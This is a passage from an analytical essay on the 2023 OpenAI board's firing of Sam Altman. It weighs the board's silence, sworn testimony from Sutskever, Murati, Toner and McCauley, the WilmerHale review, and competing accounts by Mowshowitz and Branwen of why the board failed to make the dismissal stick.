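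The second reason was to protect Murati. According to thezvi's retelling of Hagey's account, the directors felt unable to disclose how much of their information had come from her. This is a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but not every example. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's 2024 statement that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Bret Taylor, the chairman, responded that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". In November 2023, the directors could have mentioned how they learned of the ChatGPT launch without exposing Murati, since they knew this firsthand.

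As thezvi points out, protecting Murati's identity was no reason to withhold an explanation from Murati herself. The directors eventually gave her one, and early on Monday 20 November she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". By then she hoped Nadella could undo Shear's appointment. Shear's reported threat to resign suggests that he had not received a full explanation when he took the job either.

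The third reason was legal advice. A lawyer might sensibly tell directors not to publish accusations that could lead to a lawsuit. But the reported advice concerned public statements, and it is not clear that it prevented a confidential briefing for Murati, Shear or Nadella. The directors also showed little caution when they told a room of executives that Altman had lied, a serious accusation that they gave the executives no means of judging.

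After Friday, the negotiations over Altman's return probably contributed to the board's silence. He and the board argued privately over what to say publicly and when, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). On Sunday, the directors issued another statement that called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and cited Altman's "lack of transparency", but again gave no example. Their more experienced replacements also preferred to say little; in December, Altman told an investor that they "really want silence".

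### The employee letter

The employees accused the board of incompetence over these failures. They wrote that the directors' actions had made it clear the board was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in Marketing-Interactive's *Why OpenAI's comms strategy was a tragic fail*. They also said that the way the board had fired Altman and removed Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work".

The letter proves that the directors had lost the staff's support. It is weaker evidence that they were incompetent, because most of the signatories could not have known what the board had investigated or what lawyers had told it. The letter was also a bargaining tool. Murati signed it first, and over the weekend Altman had asked her whether it was time to send it to the board.

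The staff's complaint that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company" looks unfair in hindsight. The New York Times reported that she had told the directors on Saturday that she could no longer do the job.

Murati also criticised the process under oath, saying in video testimony played at the trial that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She had seen more of that process than almost anyone outside the board. But she had also helped to start it and then campaigned to reverse its outcome, so she had her own reasons to blame the directors.

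### Sutskever on the "inexperienced" board

The most direct sworn support for the claim about preparation comes from Sutskever, one of the four directors who fired Altman. In October 2025, Eddy asked him whether the process before the removal had been correct. His lawyer objected that the question was vague and called for speculation. Sutskever answered, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed." When Eddy asked why, he said, "I think it was rushed because the board was inexperienced." She asked in what, and he replied, "In board matters."

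Sutskever did not name anyone. Eddy's next questions were about Toner and McCauley, so readers of the transcript may think Sutskever meant them in particular. But he had been a director for longer than either, had written the memo and had told the others that firing Altman was appropriate. His answer covers his own conduct too, which makes it more credible as an admission. He didn't compare the directors, so his answer is less useful for judging them against each other.

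The directors rushed only the last stage of removing Altman, in which a vote on Thursday led to an announcement on Friday. They had discussed him for weeks, and Sutskever had worried about him for much longer. They could have used some of those weeks to draft an explanation, even if they had to keep it among themselves and their lawyers.

### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale came to a similar view of the process. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders or conducting a full inquiry. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that the firm also found the board had not given Altman a chance to respond and had not expected the firing to "destabilize" the company.

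WilmerHale's findings on the grounds for the firing were more favourable to the directors than the criticism of their process. It concluded that their public statement had accurately described their reasons, and that the firing followed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

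The review was substantial, covering more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews, but the new board commissioned it. Taylor and Larry Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two WilmerHale lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The Decoder reported that they later cited the findings in rejecting Toner and McCauley's public criticism of Altman. Both men had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and they had an interest in settling the dispute.

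OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders cannot see the evidence behind its conclusions. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that she was very concerned that the firm had not shared what really happened with the public. She was a witness for Musk, with whom she has four children, but her complaint about publication does not depend on her loyalties. WilmerHale interviewed advisers to the old board, but OpenAI has not published what those advisers said about the advice the directors received or whether the directors followed it.

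## Whether inexperience made the firing wrong or caused it to fail

The directors' inexperience does not by itself show that firing Altman was a bad decision or that the board lost because novices were running it, though critics tend to draw one of these conclusions. The decision should be judged mainly by how Altman had behaved, and the board's chances of winning depended partly on how much power it had to begin with.

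### Mowshowitz's defence of the decision

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that the board was right to fire Altman but handled the firing badly. He is not neutral, since he worries about the dangers of advanced AI and often criticises Altman, but he concedes most of what the critics say about the directors' conduct.

In November 2023, just after the deal to bring Altman back, he wrote that a "lack of gravitas and experience" had plagued the old board and that it had "utterly failed in its communications". He still defended the decision to fire Altman. In his view the board's only real powers were to choose the chief executive and its own members, so it had few ways to restrain Altman short of dismissing him. He believed that Altman was trying to take over the board by removing Toner, and that the directors could either fire Altman while Sutskever was willing to vote for it or let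 the takeover succeed.

At that point Mowshowitz admitted he did not know what had motivated the directors. He listed possible grounds that had little to do with honesty, such as Altman's fundraising for a chip company and price cuts that made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft. By March 2025 he had read Hagey's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, and his case rested almost entirely on Altman's honesty and treatment of colleagues. He called the story of board incompetence a distraction. He agreed that the directors had been "bad at corporate politics" and that future boards should learn to explain themselves, but he thought Altman's conduct mattered more because those directors had gone and Altman was still chief executive.

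Mowshowitz is right that a clumsy firing isn't necessarily a groundless one, but he doesn't rebut the claim about preparation. The claim that Toner and McCauley no longer matter is also of little help in judging whether they were good directors.

Mowshowitz goes too far when he writes that either the board had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman or its members "are outright lying about what happened". The directors could also have been honest but mistaken, or have given too much weight to things that were true. Experience might matter here, because someone who has supervised several chief executives has some idea of how much evasion is normal. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that all chief executives manipulate people and withhold information to some extent. Toner had less to compare Altman with, but D'Angelo, who had run a company for 14 years, reached the same conclusion.

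### The allegations against Altman

Mowshowitz thinks the allegation that Altman misrepresented McCauley's views to Sutskever would have justified the firing on its own. After Toner published her paper, Altman emailed colleagues that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". According to Hagey, he then told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board over the paper. McCauley denies saying this, and OpenAI has said that Altman remembers the matter differently.

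Altman was entitled to want Toner off the board, and Sutskever agreed with him for a while. Inventing McCauley's support for removing Toner would be much worse, because directors can't deliberate if the chief executive misreports one director's views to another. The allegation is unusually easy to check, since Sutskever heard the statement himself and McCauley knew what she had said. Altman may still have misunderstood McCauley.

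Toner says the directors were already discussing Altman's removal when the dispute happened, which counts against seeing the firing as self-defence by a director who was about to lose her seat. She said that, after years of similar behaviour, all four "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). This is her own account, but Sutskever's testimony that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year supports part of it.

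Hagey's other findings concern information that did not reach the board. In Mowshowitz's summary, Altman let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the approval of the joint safety board and did not tell the directors. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that McCauley learned of the test when an employee pulled her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. He also did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, an arrangement he has said was temporary and for tax reasons.

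Murati also complained about how Altman responded to criticism. By Hagey's account, he started bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and stopped only when Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board.

In 2026 the jury in Musk v. Altman heard the directors' reasons under oath. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events", The Mendocino Voice reported. She said the board was hearing about a toxic culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. Their accounts agree closely, but the two had fired Altman together and later wrote a joint article about it, so their agreement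 is weaker evidence than it would be from independent witnesses.

Murati is a more valuable witness in one respect, because she had campaigned to bring Altman back. He had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. She answered "Not always" when asked whether he had been candid with her by autumn 2023. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

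But Field reported that Murati also called her concerns "completely management related". She had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her, which is compatible with wanting him to keep his job. She now runs her own AI company, so she is no longer disinterested either.

Murati's testimony complicates an argument from Musk's side. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer, the governance expert, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Murati testified that she had compared Altman's account with that of Kwon, the senior executive whose opinion was in dispute, and found that they did not match. She then made sure the model went to the safety board. If this was the same episode, Schizer's opinion depended partly on a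 mistaken assumption. An untrue statement about legal advice would still be serious. Murati had also done the checking that Sutskever neglected.

### The replies from Altman and the new board

Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. Molo said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He blamed miscommunication and would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," Bloomberg Government reported.

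He also criticised the directors, calling the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal" (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, *'Are you completely trustworthy?'*). He told the jury that the board had offered little justification beyond saying that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). This is a fair complaint about the process, but by the time of the trial he had heard much more specific allegations, which a general denial does not answer.

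Altman has elsewhere attributed some of the criticism to his habit of avoiding conflict, which he says was strongest when he was starting out. This habit could explain why, as Hagey reported, he promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. A manager who hates disappointing people might do that without planning to deceive them. Avoiding conflict is a poorer explanation for telling the board that a committee had approved three product changes when it had approved one.

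The motive also matters less to a board than to a court deciding whether someone committed fraud. Directors who keep getting wrong information from a chief executive can't supervise him properly, whether or not he means to mislead them. An innocent motive would, though, be a reason to warn him before dismissing him.

In The Economist in 2024, Toner and McCauley accused Altman of resisting the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers replied for the new board. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they cited the WilmerHale review to argue that safety concerns had not required a change of leadership. They also played down the launch of ChatGPT, writing that the underlying model had been available for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen the success of what was then a research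 project.

Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accused them of answering a charge the old board had never made. The board had fired Altman over candour, a word Marcus said their article did not contain. He also pointed out that a model for programmers differs from a chatbot for the public.

Marcus has the stronger argument, although he exaggerates when he talks of defamation. Taylor and Summers offer a plausible reason why Altman might not have thought ChatGPT worth reporting, which weakens that example. But their reply, as The Decoder and Marcus describe it, does not address the alleged misstatement about McCauley, which is much harder to excuse as a failure to predict commercial success.

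### Dependence on Murati

The best argument against the directors' decision is that they may not have checked their evidence. Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. In his memo, he suggested that the directors speak to other people at OpenAI, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about following up.

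Farrow and Marantz, as Mowshowitz quotes them, found an accumulation of incidents in the memos rather than a "smoking gun", and many of the incidents might be easy to dismiss individually. Mowshowitz thinks that together they show a clear pattern. But such a pattern is more convincing when the incidents come from separate sources. If one colleague supplied most of them, any grudge or misunderstanding on her part could affect the whole collection.

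Farrow and Marantz also reviewed notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. He reached a similar view of Altman independently of Murati, though he now runs a competitor. His notes make the pattern more credible today, but there is no sign that the directors had read them in November 2023.

The directors had learned enough without Murati's help to justify a serious loss of confidence in Altman. It is more doubtful whether what they knew justified dismissing him without a hearing, and more experienced directors might have disagreed about that too.

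### The argument that the board had a weak hand

Many commentators in 2023 assumed that a competent board could have removed Altman easily. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought they had forgotten OpenAI's history. Altman co-founded the organisation, helped fund it and, with Musk, was one of its first two directors. He devised the for-profit company, oversaw its contracts with Microsoft and interviewed the people it hired. He also voted for the directors who later fired him, and Branwen wrote that they had power over him "because he gave it to them".

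Branwen used the same history to explain why the directors trusted Altman for so long. Someone scheming to escape oversight would be unlikely to have designed a board that could fire him, or to have turned down shares in the company. Branwen guesses that Altman was sincere and changed his mind when OpenAI became enormously valuable. Altman has not accepted that he wanted sole control. He told the jury that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

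The argument about power does not depend on that guess. The directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman but much less influence over the people who would have to run OpenAI without him.

Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. When the board fired him, OpenAI was close to a deal with the investment firm Thrive that valued the company at $86 billion and would let many employees cash out millions of dollars in equity. Within hours, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. OpenAI's founding rules limited the directors' financial stakes but not the staff's. Branwen points out that nobody planned for this in 2018 and 2019 because such a valuation would have seemed absurd.

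Microsoft then made it much easier to leave by offering to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow Altman. Without such an offer, people who resign in protest usually lose their salaries and their projects.

At least one person signed the employee letter for a reason other than money. Campbell, the former safety researcher, testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her reason is still consistent with Branwen's argument, because Microsoft's offer gave even an employee who shared the old board's concerns a reason to oppose the board.

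The directors had few alternatives. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that the talks were very brief and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

### The argument that the board played badly

Mowshowitz does not think Altman was bound to win. In November 2023 he called Altman's handling of the crisis masterful, but in March 2025 he wrote that Altman prevailed "because the opposition played badly, not because he played so well". He stressed Altman's mistakes, above all letting three directors leave without replacing them. He counted five of the nine directors at the start of 2023 as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. Branwen had read the old board differently and doubted, for example, that Hoffman was a loyalist.

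Mowshowitz also gives a structural explanation. He wrote that Altman was willing to "burn down OpenAI" and the board was not. Altman says he was prepared to go back into a "burning building" to rescue the company, provided the old board left. The directors gave way when the company seemed likely to collapse, which Marcus treats as proof that they had wanted OpenAI to survive all along. Their unwillingness to let it collapse also meant they could not hold out against employees who were prepared to leave.

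Readers of Mowshowitz's 2023 post, and of a related discussion in which Branwen took part, proposed several things the board could have done:

- **Call a meeting of all six directors.** Altman could have answered the allegations before a vote. But the four needed every one of their votes, and he might have won one of them over. Sutskever's reversal three days after the firing suggests that this was a real risk.
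- **Fill the empty seats first.** The four votes that could dismiss Altman could also appoint new directors. Mowshowitz replied that Altman would have taken this as a vote of no confidence and might have retaliated, though he would have considered it.
- **Hire advisers who understood corporate politics** and prepare for a fight.
- **Ask Altman to explain publicly why he might need restraining**, so that outsiders would sympathise with the board if it ever had to act.

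Filling the vacant seats was the most promising idea because it could have brought in the corporate experience the board lacked and made the majority less dependent on Sutskever. But it would have taken time, and the directors would have had to find people willing to join during a dispute. Advisers would have been much easier to get. The public explanation would probably have achieved little, because Altman had already said publicly that the board could fire him.

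One of the board's worst errors, misjudging how employees would react to Altman's removal, had little to do with experience on boards. Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees "to feel strongly either way", although he had worked with them for almost eight years and was far better placed to judge their mood than Toner or McCauley. He also said he had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", so he had considered the board vote but misjudged how much outside support the board would need.

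### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

A good explanation on the first day would have changed little if Branwen is right, but if Mowshowitz is right, it would have kept enough executives and staff on the board's side for a new chief executive to take over.

Murati still wanted the decision undone after the directors had explained it to her, which is some evidence for Branwen's view. But by then the executives had turned against the board and Altman was negotiating his return, so her reaction on Monday doesn't show what she would have done if the directors had confided in her on Thursday. Microsoft's statement on Friday that it remained committed to her and her team slightly supports Mowshowitz's view, since it suggests that the board's main partner might have accepted her.

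Almost everyone signed the employee letter, so the number of signatures can't settle the question. Their timing would be more informative. Branwen's explanation would look stronger if most employees signed only after Microsoft offered them jobs, or if those with valuable shares signed much earlier than recent hires. Messages in which employees said they would have stayed if the board had given them a reason would support Mowshowitz's explanation, as would records from Thrive or Microsoft showing that either was prepared to work with Murati until the board failed to explain itself.

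Comparisons with other companies help only if the investors also sided with the chief executive. Uber's co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive in 2017 under pressure from investors worried about his ethics, whereas OpenAI's directors had to act against their investors' wishes.
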